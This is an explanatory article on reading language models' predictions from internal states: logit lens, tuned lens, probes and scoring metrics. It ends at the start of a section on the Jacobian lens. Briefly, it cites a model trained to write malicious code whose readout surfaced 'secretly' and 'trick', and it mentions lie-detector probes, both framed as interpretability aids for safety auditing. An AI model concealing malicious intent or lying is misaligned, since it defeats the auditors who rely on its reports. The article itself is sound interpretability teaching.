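# How reliable are methods that read a language model's predictions from its internal states?

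## What does it mean to read a prediction before the model writes anything?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and uses only the last layer's result to choose a word. The earlier layers also produce intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers, and over the past decade researchers have developed several ways to turn these numbers into words or labels. A *readout* is any prediction or label that someone computes from a model's internal states without sampling text from it.

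Whether a readout is reliable depends on what it is supposed to measure, which is less obvious than it sounds. We first need to explain the underlying mechanism.

### From text to probabilities

The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. From there on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, defined it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and later work has largely followed them.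 If h₀ is the embedding and Δ₁ to Δ_L are what the L layers add, the vector at the end is

h_L = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at the last position starts as the embedding of "in", a vector that has nothing to do with Paris. Each layer then adds to this vector in two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, such as the one for "Tower", and never from later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on the vector at a single position, and researchers often credit it with supplying stored facts. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

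After the last layer come three fixed steps. The final normalisation rescales the vector. The *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, converts it into one score per token, and these scores are the *logits*. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole thing as

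p = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

where LN is the normalisation and W_U the unembedding. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The network's part ends there. A separate sampling step picks one token, either by a random draw with those probabilities or by always taking the largest, appends it to the text, and starts the model again on the longer text. So a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred runs, one after another. (Each run in fact yields a distribution at every position of the input, but only the one at the last position matters for writing.)

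### Reading the state early

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so the model's last steps can be applied early. The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *tuned lens*, which applies a learned correction for each layer before those steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which first applies the average effect of a layer's state on the final-layer states at the current and later positions. All three count as lenses because they produce scores over the vocabulary.

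A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from the model's states, such as whether a film review is positive. A simpler method uses answer-token probabilities. The experimenter poses a multiple-choice question, runs the model once, and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. These are the model's real output probabilities, but *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) recounts earlier findings that they are biased towards labels that appear often or last among the examples in the prompt, or that were common in the training text.

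Some other methods have a language model describe an internal state in sentences. Patchscopes inserts the state into a second prompt, and LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about it. These methods generate text, so they are not readouts, but they are a useful comparison. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the describing model may reconstruct the original input from the state and infer a plausible explanation from that input.

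Reading a prediction before the model writes anything can save computation. If an answer comes only after a thousand tokens of reasoning, getting it by letting the model write takes a thousand runs of the model, while a readout takes one. A readout can also show content that the model never writes, and it can help a safety auditor learn what a model is doing without relying on the model's own account. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code, and found *secretly* and *trick* among the words in the readout.

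A lens applied to a middle layer often produces what looks like a first draft of the output. nostalgebraist noticed that the distributions from successive layers of GPT-2 make sense and gradually approach the final one. After the words "model with 175", for instance, the top token was "million" at some middle layers and a comma by the end. (The text continued with "billion".) Belrose and colleagues generalized this into the view that each layer makes a small update to a latent prediction of the next token, and they called the sequence of distributions the *prediction trajectory*. The additive structure of the residual stream makes this view natural, as does weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favors many small changes over one big change.

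There is a good deal of evidence that models revise their predictions in some way from layer to layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. At the first layer, the top token was one of the ten most common in English Wikipedia more than three-quarters of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Almost 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them. However, a lens trained to match the final output will itself fall back on common words when the internal state contains little useful information, so the guesses may come partly from the lens. Gupta and colleagues ran further checks on the lens to confirm that the results reflect information in the early layers.

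Other results fit gradual revision less well. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave the small open model Qwen3-4B 100 commonsense questions, each with four options, and read every layer with the logit lens. The top-ranked option was correct 26% of the time just before layer 25, which is about chance, then 87% at layer 25 and 86% at the last layer. That looks much more like a decision than refinement, but the choice of lens matters here too. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, Lombardo and colleagues used a learned correction to recover the eventual top token from layer 1 at about 20% of positions, while the plain logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final layers. An abrupt jump in the logit lens may therefore only mark the layer where an answer becomes readable through the unembedding, and the model could have already favored that answer in earlier layers.

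The last layers also do more than refine an existing prediction. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that end just before a word like "daughter". About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens showed very high probability on family words, but that probability dipped in the final layers of almost every model. The circuit hypothesis, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) sets beside iterative refinement, is a rival account in which individual components do specialised jobs along separate pathways. It is fair to call what a lens prints at a middle layer a "provisional prediction", but it is a further claim that the layer's job was to produce one.

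### Three things people call a prediction

Strictly speaking, a model predicts only the *next token*. At the end of a run, it produces this prediction as a full probability distribution over possible tokens, which anyone can compare with a readout.

Often, though, people care about the *eventual answer*. If a model writes a chain of thought (the reasoning text before its final answer) to solve a hard sum, the next token after the question will probably be something like "First". The answer may come five hundred tokens later, and because each token is sampled, some of them could have been different. A readout of the eventual answer is therefore a forecast of something the model's current state may not yet determine.

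A model's next token can differ from the right answer even when the prompt calls for the answer at once. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to the model Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest of their main family stories, which chain ten relationships together. The lens ranked the right word first up to half of the time at middle layers but 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. They suspect that the prompt lacked a format used in the model's training. The middle-layer readings therefore predicted the next token poorly but were a better guide to the answer than the model's output was.

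A readout can also show an *active concept*, which the model may never put into words. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while focusing on the value of 3² − 2. They applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". The readout went from *arithmetic* and *math* at early layers through *nine* to *seven*, then switched in the last few layers to *edly*, the actual next token. Across many such trials, the target hardly ever appeared without the instruction. Counting *seven* as a failed prediction of *edly* would therefore be a mistake.

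A concept that is active while the model reads a prompt can later become its answer. In another test, the prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and *elephant* ranked near the top of the readout at a comma in that prompt. When the experimenters then started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely word for that thought was "elephant".

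### Will output, contains, uses

If a readout shows "Paris" at some middle layer, one might infer that the model will output "Paris", that its state contains information about Paris, or that its computation uses that information. Each inference needs its own evidence. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Barez and colleagues add that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that have no effect on later computation. In the copying experiment, *seven* is wrong as a forecast of the next token but is good evidence of what the state contains. It does not show whether the model uses that information, since the copied sentence does not depend on it.

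The claim about output is easy to test, at least for the next token, by letting the model finish and comparing its output with the prediction. Testing the claim about content requires decoding the information on new cases and checking that the decoder is not computing the information itself. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does about as well as the real probe, the real probe's accuracy is little evidence for the claim. Testing the claim about use requires changing the state, not just reading it, and observing the effect on the output.

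*Ablation* removes a component or direction from the model's states. If a probe has found a direction w that carries some property, the experimenter can subtract the part of the state h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model then performs worse at its task, the removed information probably mattered, although removing it may also have damaged something else. If performance doesn't change, the model may still have been using the information, because it can hold a second copy or reach the same result in another way.

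*Activation patching* replaces part of a state with the same part from another run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of" leads to "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one substitution, the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" from the Eiffel run. The output becomes "Paris", so in that setting the state is sufficient to produce the answer. Yet the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the same state, so its top token is not the answer the state produces.

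### Scoring a readout

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of cases in which the readout's most likely token is also the model's. It is easy to grasp, and it ignores everything below first place. *KL divergence* compares whole distributions. With p for the model's final probabilities and q for the readout's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary and the result in bits. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the readout gives too little probability to tokens that the model favours.

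Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results. Suppose there are only two tokens, with final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the readout gives 0.55 and 0.45. The top token is the same, but the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.45), or about 0.42 bits, because the readout gives the two tokens much closer probabilities. If the final probabilities are instead 0.51 and 0.49 and the readout gives 0.49 and 0.51, the top token differs, but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits and the distributions are the same for most purposes. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example gives about 0.59 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, as *interpreting GPT* acknowledges in an addendum after readers raised the point.

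*Perplexity* scores a readout against the actual text. It is 2 raised to the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the readout gave to each token that came next. A readout that always gives the true next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as a blind guess among eight options. Lower is better, but an exact readout of a poor model will score poorly because the model predicts the text poorly.

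The usual measure of a probe that sorts cases into two kinds is its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two truthful statements 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Because AUC measures only ranking, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still flag most truthful statements if someone sets the threshold too low.

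## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a middle layer into a prediction?

The logit lens follows directly from the sum that makes up the residual stream. If we split that sum at some layer ℓ, the final state is whatever the stream holds at that point plus everything that the later layers add:

h_L = h_ℓ + (Δ_{ℓ+1} + … + Δ_L)

The model's output is softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)). Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting every update in the bracket to zero, which leaves

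LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ))

The logit lens gives the output that the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens matches the model's real output exactly. At earlier layers, it resembles the real output only if the remaining layers do little or mostly strengthen what is already there.

A single layer may do fairly little. Belrose and colleagues deleted the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, and only deleting the first did serious damage, while each of the other deletions barely raised the model's perplexity. But applying the logit lens after layer 10 is equivalent to deleting the remaining 22 layers at once, and many small updates add up to a large one if they point in the same direction.

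A toy example shows how the logit lens can go wrong. It has no normalisation, a stream with two coordinates, and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "London" and (1, 1) for "the". Multiplying a token's vector by the state coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives the token's logit. A middle state of (1, 2) gives logits of 2, 4 and 3, so the logit lens puts "London" first with a probability of 0.67. If the later layers add (2, −1) on every prompt, the final state is (3, 1), the logits are 6, 2 and 4, and the model outputs "Paris" with a probability of 0.87.

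The lens got this wrong even though the later layers did nothing specific to the prompt. We could correct the error by learning the constant (2, −1) from examples and adding it to the middle state before applying the unembedding.

Adding a constant can't fix every fault. Suppose the middle layers swap the two coordinates, so that a middle state of (1, 3) ends up as (3, 1), which is "Paris", and a middle state of (3, 1) ends up as (1, 3), which is "London". The logit lens is wrong every time. No single constant fixes both cases, because the first requires adding (2, −2) and the second requires adding (−2, 2). A matrix that swaps the coordinates fixes both. The tuned lens learns both a matrix and a constant, and most of the dispute about it is about what else a learned matrix can do.

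### GPT-2 and the models after it

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing as GPT-2, in which case the unembedding would turn the middle layers into gibberish. The lens may work anyway because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer unless there is some reason for them to change.

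The logit lens worked well on GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran the largest version, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as a recurring "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the start of "autoregressive", it first showed "oreceptor" and only later the right ending. By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually already ranked near the top.

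More surprisingly, the readings resembled the final output more than the input as soon as the first layer had run, even though that layer receives little more than the embedding of the current token. According to an addendum to the post, however, this jump is much smaller when measured against the input instead of the output, and the input token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, far above where chance would put most tokens.

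In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice in the text. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model's states must have carried enough information about the first "plasma" all along for the model to copy it, in some form that the unembedding did not pick up. A word's absence from a logit-lens readout is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

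In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on other models, including GPT-Neo from the research group EleutherAI, and got so little from them that he changed the method. The altered version skips all the remaining layers except the last one, which it runs as usual. Belrose and colleagues call this a partial success. When GPT-Neo-2.7B was given the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced transformers, even the altered lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

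They found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these models, the top token was often the *input* token, the word the model had just read. Taken as a prediction, this would mean that the model predicts every word will be repeated. The lens is picking up real information about the current word rather than a guess about the next one, but the readout doesn't show which of the two it contains.

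Part of the explanation may be that some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a state that is still close to a word's embedding tends to score highly on that word. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) report that the earliest layers of Mamba decode to the input token, and they attribute this to the shared matrix. Mamba is a recurrent network that passes information along the text through a compressed state and has no attention. RWKV, another recurrent network, doesn't have this problem, and its early readings are much better. Sharing the matrix can't fully explain the problem, since GPT-2 also shares it and its readings move away from the input token almost at once. How quickly the first layers overwrite the embedding presumably matters too.

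### Bias and drift

Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, its probabilities can be systematically off. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text and did the same for the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match for every token, even if the lens was wrong at many individual positions. They measured the difference between the two sets of averages with the KL divergence.

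For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about one-sixteenth of the probability that the model gives them, on a geometric average weighted towards the tokens the model uses most. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of two separate models, Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B, is only 0.0068 bits, or a difference of about half of one per cent on the same average.

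Bias in the logit lens can look like a change in the model's prediction from one layer to another. If the probability of "million" falls between layer 20 and layer 40, the model may have revised its prediction after processing more of the sentence. But the logit lens may also overrate "million" at layer 20 on every prompt, in which case the probability would have fallen regardless of the sentence. Belrose and colleagues make this point with a betting argument. A rational agent's beliefs do not move in a direction that an observer can foresee, because the observer could then bet against them and win. Someone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates could make unlimited money by betting against its predictions.

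They attribute the problem to two properties of the stream. One is that it often contains a few *outlier dimensions*, coordinates whose values vary far more than the rest, spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, so one enormous coordinate can shrink all the others. A lens may therefore give poor predictions just because such a coordinate appears where the unembedding was not trained to handle it.

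The other property is *representational drift*. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary together across many tokens. With the outliers removed, neighbouring layers of Pythia-12B were similar, and the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer often differed sharply even from the layers just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens because it reads earlier layers with the unembedding, which is fitted only to the final layer.

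*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a transformer built so that people can interpret its individual units. Even in this model, the units' outputs in the middle layers are illegible when read through the plain unembedding. Oskin attributes this to a rotation of the coordinates, and finds that a tuned lens for each layer makes the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier. This fits drift well, but the earlier visibility could also have a less favorable explanation, discussed below.

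### Learning the correction

The tuned lens puts a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned constant b_ℓ in front of the logit lens, with a separate pair for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a constant is an *affine* map, and Belrose and colleagues call each pair of matrix and constant a *translator*. The constant accounts for updates that are the same on average for every prompt, like the (2, −1) in the toy case, while the matrix accounts for coordinates that have been swapped, stretched or rotated.

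To find the two, they run the model on ordinary text and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the average of

KL(p_final ‖ TunedLens(h_ℓ))

as small as possible. The model itself stays frozen. The target is the model's own output distribution, whether or not the text went on that way, so if a model believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a good tuned lens for it should come to say Sydney too.

Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens and departs from it only where this lowers the loss. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Where possible, the text is held out from the model's own training data. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, each translator has about 2.6 million parameters. Learning a new unembedding for each layer would take 80 million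 per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that this needed much more training and often still gave worse predictions.

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a simpler correction. They fitted a matrix that turns the state at one layer into the state at a later one, by ordinary least squares:

minimise the sum of ‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖² over the examples

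The GPT-2 test used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Until layer 44 of 48, the top prediction from this linear shortcut matched the model's more often than the logit lens's did, by more than 20 percentage points. In the early layers, the shortcut matched 28% to 45% of the time. The difference was even larger in BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks in a sentence, because reading its first ten layers directly almost never gave the model's output. The researchers also judged by hand whether the top five BERT tokens made grammatical sense in the sentence, and found that 85.4% did with the shortcut, compared with 52.8% without it.

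The shortcut's least-squares fit penalizes every error in the final state, including errors that have no effect on the output, while the tuned lens is penalized only for errors that change the output probabilities. In the toy case, adding (1, 1) to the final state raises all three logits by 2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the shortcut would be penalized. The tuned lens therefore has the better target for reading off predictions, but the shortcut can connect any two layers, including two in the middle. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes the shortcut much smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck one-hundredth of its width, which would be 16 numbers for the largest GPT-2.

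### What the correction buys

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's at every layer and varied less between separately trained models. The tuned lens also produced sensible sequences of predictions across the layers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens's output had been close to unreadable. Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens also did better than the logit lens in Mamba and RWKV, so the benefit does not depend on attention.

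The tuned lens also has far less bias than the logit lens, but the training loss more or less enforces this. If the lens had a free constant for every token, minimising the loss would make its average probabilities exactly equal to the model's. It instead has a free constant for every coordinate of the state, which is not quite as flexible but can still remove much of the bias. Low bias also doesn't show that a lens is useful, since one that ignored the state and always returned the model's average distribution would have zero bias.

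A better test uses information that the lens was not trained on. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia-12B on eleven multiple-choice tasks and found, for each question, the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing. They compared this layer with the point in the model's *training* after which its answer to the question stopped changing, because questions learned later are presumably harder and should take more layers. With the tuned lens, the two correlated positively on all eleven tasks. The correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight tasks and weaker on the other three. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens, so the logit lens would have led a researcher to conclude that questions learned later take fewer layers.

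A tuned lens may still work after its model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. On chat transcripts, it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, its divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna lens. This is encouraging for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, but one pair of models from 2023 is limited evidence, and Vicuna's fine-tuning was light by the standards of current chat models.

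Learned readouts can also become less reliable when the prompt changes. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a model's states under one prompt, where its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was between 0.77 and 0.83. After the prompt was adapted to the task, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so the states had shifted enough to disrupt the probe even though the task hadn't changed. The paper tested a probe rather than a lens, but a translator could fail in the same way, since it is also trained on one sample of states and then applied to others.

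The most detailed recent comparison of the two lenses comes from Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*. The model is GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and twelve layers, and the test text is 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The scores are the share of positions at which the readout's top token was the word that really came next:

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
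| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The table measures accuracy on the text, so the last row shows GPT-2 Small's own accuracy, and a perfect copy of the model would score 39%. The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens at every layer before the last, by at most 8 percentage points. At layer 2 it does about as well as the logit lens does at layer 6. But with both lenses, accuracy rises slowly up to layer 4 and quickly from layer 7 to layer 9, so a researcher could have used either one to find where GPT-2 Small does most of its predicting. The embedding row is uninformative because a lens that always guessed "the" would do slightly better than 3.5%, since that word makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens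 in Wikipedia text by Gupta and colleagues' count.

GPT-2 is also the family in which the logit lens worked best from the start, and it is old by 2026 standards. Results on newer models are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open model can stand in for a closed one, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out yes-or-no questions. The choice of lens made no significant difference, but the check used a single training run and only some of the layers, so it could have missed a modest effect.

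*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that how much the tuned lens helps depends on the model family. On geography questions, it made the answer much easier to read in the middle of a Gemma model, raising the study's readability score at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70, but it did not remove an anomaly at the last layer. It removed a similar anomaly in a Qwen model and made little difference in Pythia.

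The same study then used both lenses to choose a layer for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards a chosen answer. It tested steering at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one for each of five kinds of question. The layer where the logit lens read the answer most clearly was the best or nearly the best for four of the five. The tuned lens identified such a layer only for geography, even though it predicts the output better. For analogies it pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering there had 8% of the possible effect. For arithmetic it pointed to layer 25 instead of 23, and steering there pushed the output slightly away from the chosen answer. The study's explanation is that steering works through the plain unembedding directions, which the logit lens measures and the tuned lens corrects away.

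On images, the tuned lens has so far mostly done worse than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both to language models that receive pictures as sequences of visual tokens, and counted how many of these tokens got an interpretable reading. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens gained 1.8 points on one combination of language model and image encoder and did worse on the other three. In one of those three, it helped in the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points between layers 24 and 31. The study trained its translators on about 1.15 million visual tokens, less than a fiftieth of what the original recipe used, which may partly explain the poor results. A more fundamental problem may be that the tuned lens learns to match the model's output at each position. Developers do not usually train such models to predict anything at image positions, so the output there may not be a useful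 target.

### Translation or anticipation?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it may give the model's answer before the model has computed it. Training rewards the lens for using any regularity that links a middle state to the final output. That regularity may be a change of coordinates, which the lens is meant to undo, or only a correlation, where the state contains a clue from which the output usually follows.

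The state at one position does not determine the model's output, because later layers also use the states at earlier positions. Let p̄ be the average of the model's final distributions p over all the contexts that lead to a given state h. For each context, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the lens's distribution q is −Σ p · log₂ q. Averaged over the contexts, this becomes −Σ p̄ · log₂ q, which is smallest when q equals p̄. An ideal tuned lens, with no limit on the form of the map, would therefore return p̄. This is a forecast of the model's output, and it would be the same whether the model had already computed the answer or would only do so ten layers later.

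The toy case with the swapped coordinates shows this. There, the middle state (1, 3) led to the final state (3, 1) and "Paris", and we supposed that (1, 3) already meant "Paris" in another coordinate system. But (1, 3) could instead mean "France" in the middle layer, and (3, 1) "England", with a later layer looking up the capital. The middle states and outputs are the same under both interpretations, so the training loss and the learned matrix are too. However well the lens matches the output, then, the match can't show whether the lens is translating a prediction that the layer contains or doing the model's lookup for it.

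In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that something like the second story happens in practice. The tuned lens's readouts "skip to the answer" too early, where one would hope to see intermediate concepts. For the prompt "The currency of the country that contains Kyoto is the", for example, the tuned lens would show *yen* at a layer where the model has only worked out *Japan*. Barez and colleagues repeat the finding in their survey and add that the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens. They describe the tuned lens as a tool for finding out what a model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing.

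Gurnee and colleagues saw the same symptom in their own method, the *template lens*, which makes their diagnosis more convincing. The template lens is not trained against the output distribution. For each word, it averages the model's states at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then finds the direction that best separates those states from the others. Like the tuned lens, though, it fits a linear predictor of what the model is about to say. If two such different fits both jump ahead, the likely cause is the fitting to the output, rather than a quirk of how Belrose and colleagues trained their translators.

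There are two replies. In the first, Belrose and colleagues argue that because the target is the model's own output and not the true next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. They are right about knowledge, since a tuned lens is much less likely than a probe trained on correct answers to pick up facts that the model never learned. But the objection is about when the lens computes something. Everything that the later layers compute is part of the model's output, so a lens that computes some of it early will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

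The other reply is that the map is too simple to compute much. Oliver's Notes, a personal website, says that an affine map can realign a prediction already in a layer but cannot create one. This is a real limit when a prediction requires combining clues. Suppose that the state records two yes-or-no facts in two coordinates and that the right output is "same" if they agree and "different" if they don't. No affine map gets all four combinations right, so if a tuned lens does, some layer of the model must already have compared the facts. A translator also works on one position at a time, so unlike attention, it cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the text.

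Looking up one thing from another is a different matter. If "France" has its own direction in the state, a matrix can send that direction to "Paris" in a single step, and it can do so for a great many pairs at once. Quite a lot of what a language model does may be of roughly this kind, including the recall of well-known facts and the completion of set phrases. So the affine restriction rules out anticipating a calculation and allows anticipating an association, and on this point the flat version of the reply is wrong. (The ablations in which Belrose and colleagues found that the directions important to the lens are important to the model as well do not settle this either, since the direction for "France" would matter to both.)

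There is some evidence that the tuned lens often can't anticipate the final prediction until the model has run through many of its layers. Gupta and colleagues find that when Pythia-6.9B eventually predicts a determiner such as "the", that word first reaches the top of the tuned-lens ranking at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20, and single-token answers to factual questions at around layer 15.

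But some of their other results are easier to explain by word association. When the answer to a factual question takes three tokens, as in "New York City", the first appears at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the later tokens require less computation. That may be so, but we would also expect this pattern from a lens that has learned which words follow which. "City" is a good guess after "York" whatever the question was, and the state from which the lens predicts "City" begins as the embedding of "York".

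The same doubt applies to Gupta and colleagues' finding that a model's first layers predict common words. The logit lens shows mostly rare words at those layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing at early layers, where rare words come up simply because they make up most of the vocabulary. They ran two checks to rule out the tuned lens as the source of the common words. In the first, the tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the average in the model's final output. This is weak evidence because, as explained above, a lens that ignored its input and always returned the average distribution would also pass.

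In a second, better check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of the word "the" in the loss cut by a factor of a thousand, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, so the dominance of common words does not come from their weight in the loss. It may still come from the objective, which rewards predicting common words wherever a state contains little information about what comes next. We can therefore safely conclude that the first layers contain little information about the next word, but the lens can't show that they make a guess.

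Coherent-looking output does not guarantee that a readout is reliable. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues applied both lenses to directions taken from the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how closely related the top tokens were for each direction. With the logit lens, one set of attention weights scored 0.116, compared with 0.070 when the weights were randomly shuffled. With the tuned lens, the scores were 0.167 and 0.116. Random directions thus gave word lists as coherent through the tuned lens as real directions did through the logit lens, so some of the coherence came from the tuned lens's translator. Judging a readout by whether its words seem to belong together therefore requires a random control run through the same lens.

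The objection doesn't matter for forecasting the model's next token from a middle layer, where anticipation is harmless and the tuned lens is the better tool. It does matter for finding out *when* a model arrives at its answer. The logit lens tends to show the answer too late, because it misses a prediction that the model represents in other coordinates, while the tuned lens tends to show it too early. If "yen" appears at layer 12 through the tuned lens and at layer 22 through the logit lens, the model probably arrived at it somewhere in between, although bias in the logit lens can make even that estimate wrong.

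The tuned lens is better at confirming that a model's state contains an intermediate step than at ruling it out. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B, all open models, on questions with an unspoken middle step, like *Japan* in the Kyoto example. It checks how highly the lens ranks that step at each layer, at the last token of the name in the question (here, "Kyoto"). The lens's training doesn't favour the middle step there unless the model would be likely to write it next, so a high rank for *Japan* is decent evidence that the state contains it. A low rank could mean that the model took another route, or that the translator discarded *Japan* because it didn't help match the next token, which is what the translator learned to do.

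## What does the Jacobian lens read, and is it more reliable?

The tuned lens learns its correction from the model's final predictions, so it can show a prediction before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which bases its correction on how small changes in the middle layers affect the final states.

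### From a small change to a list of words

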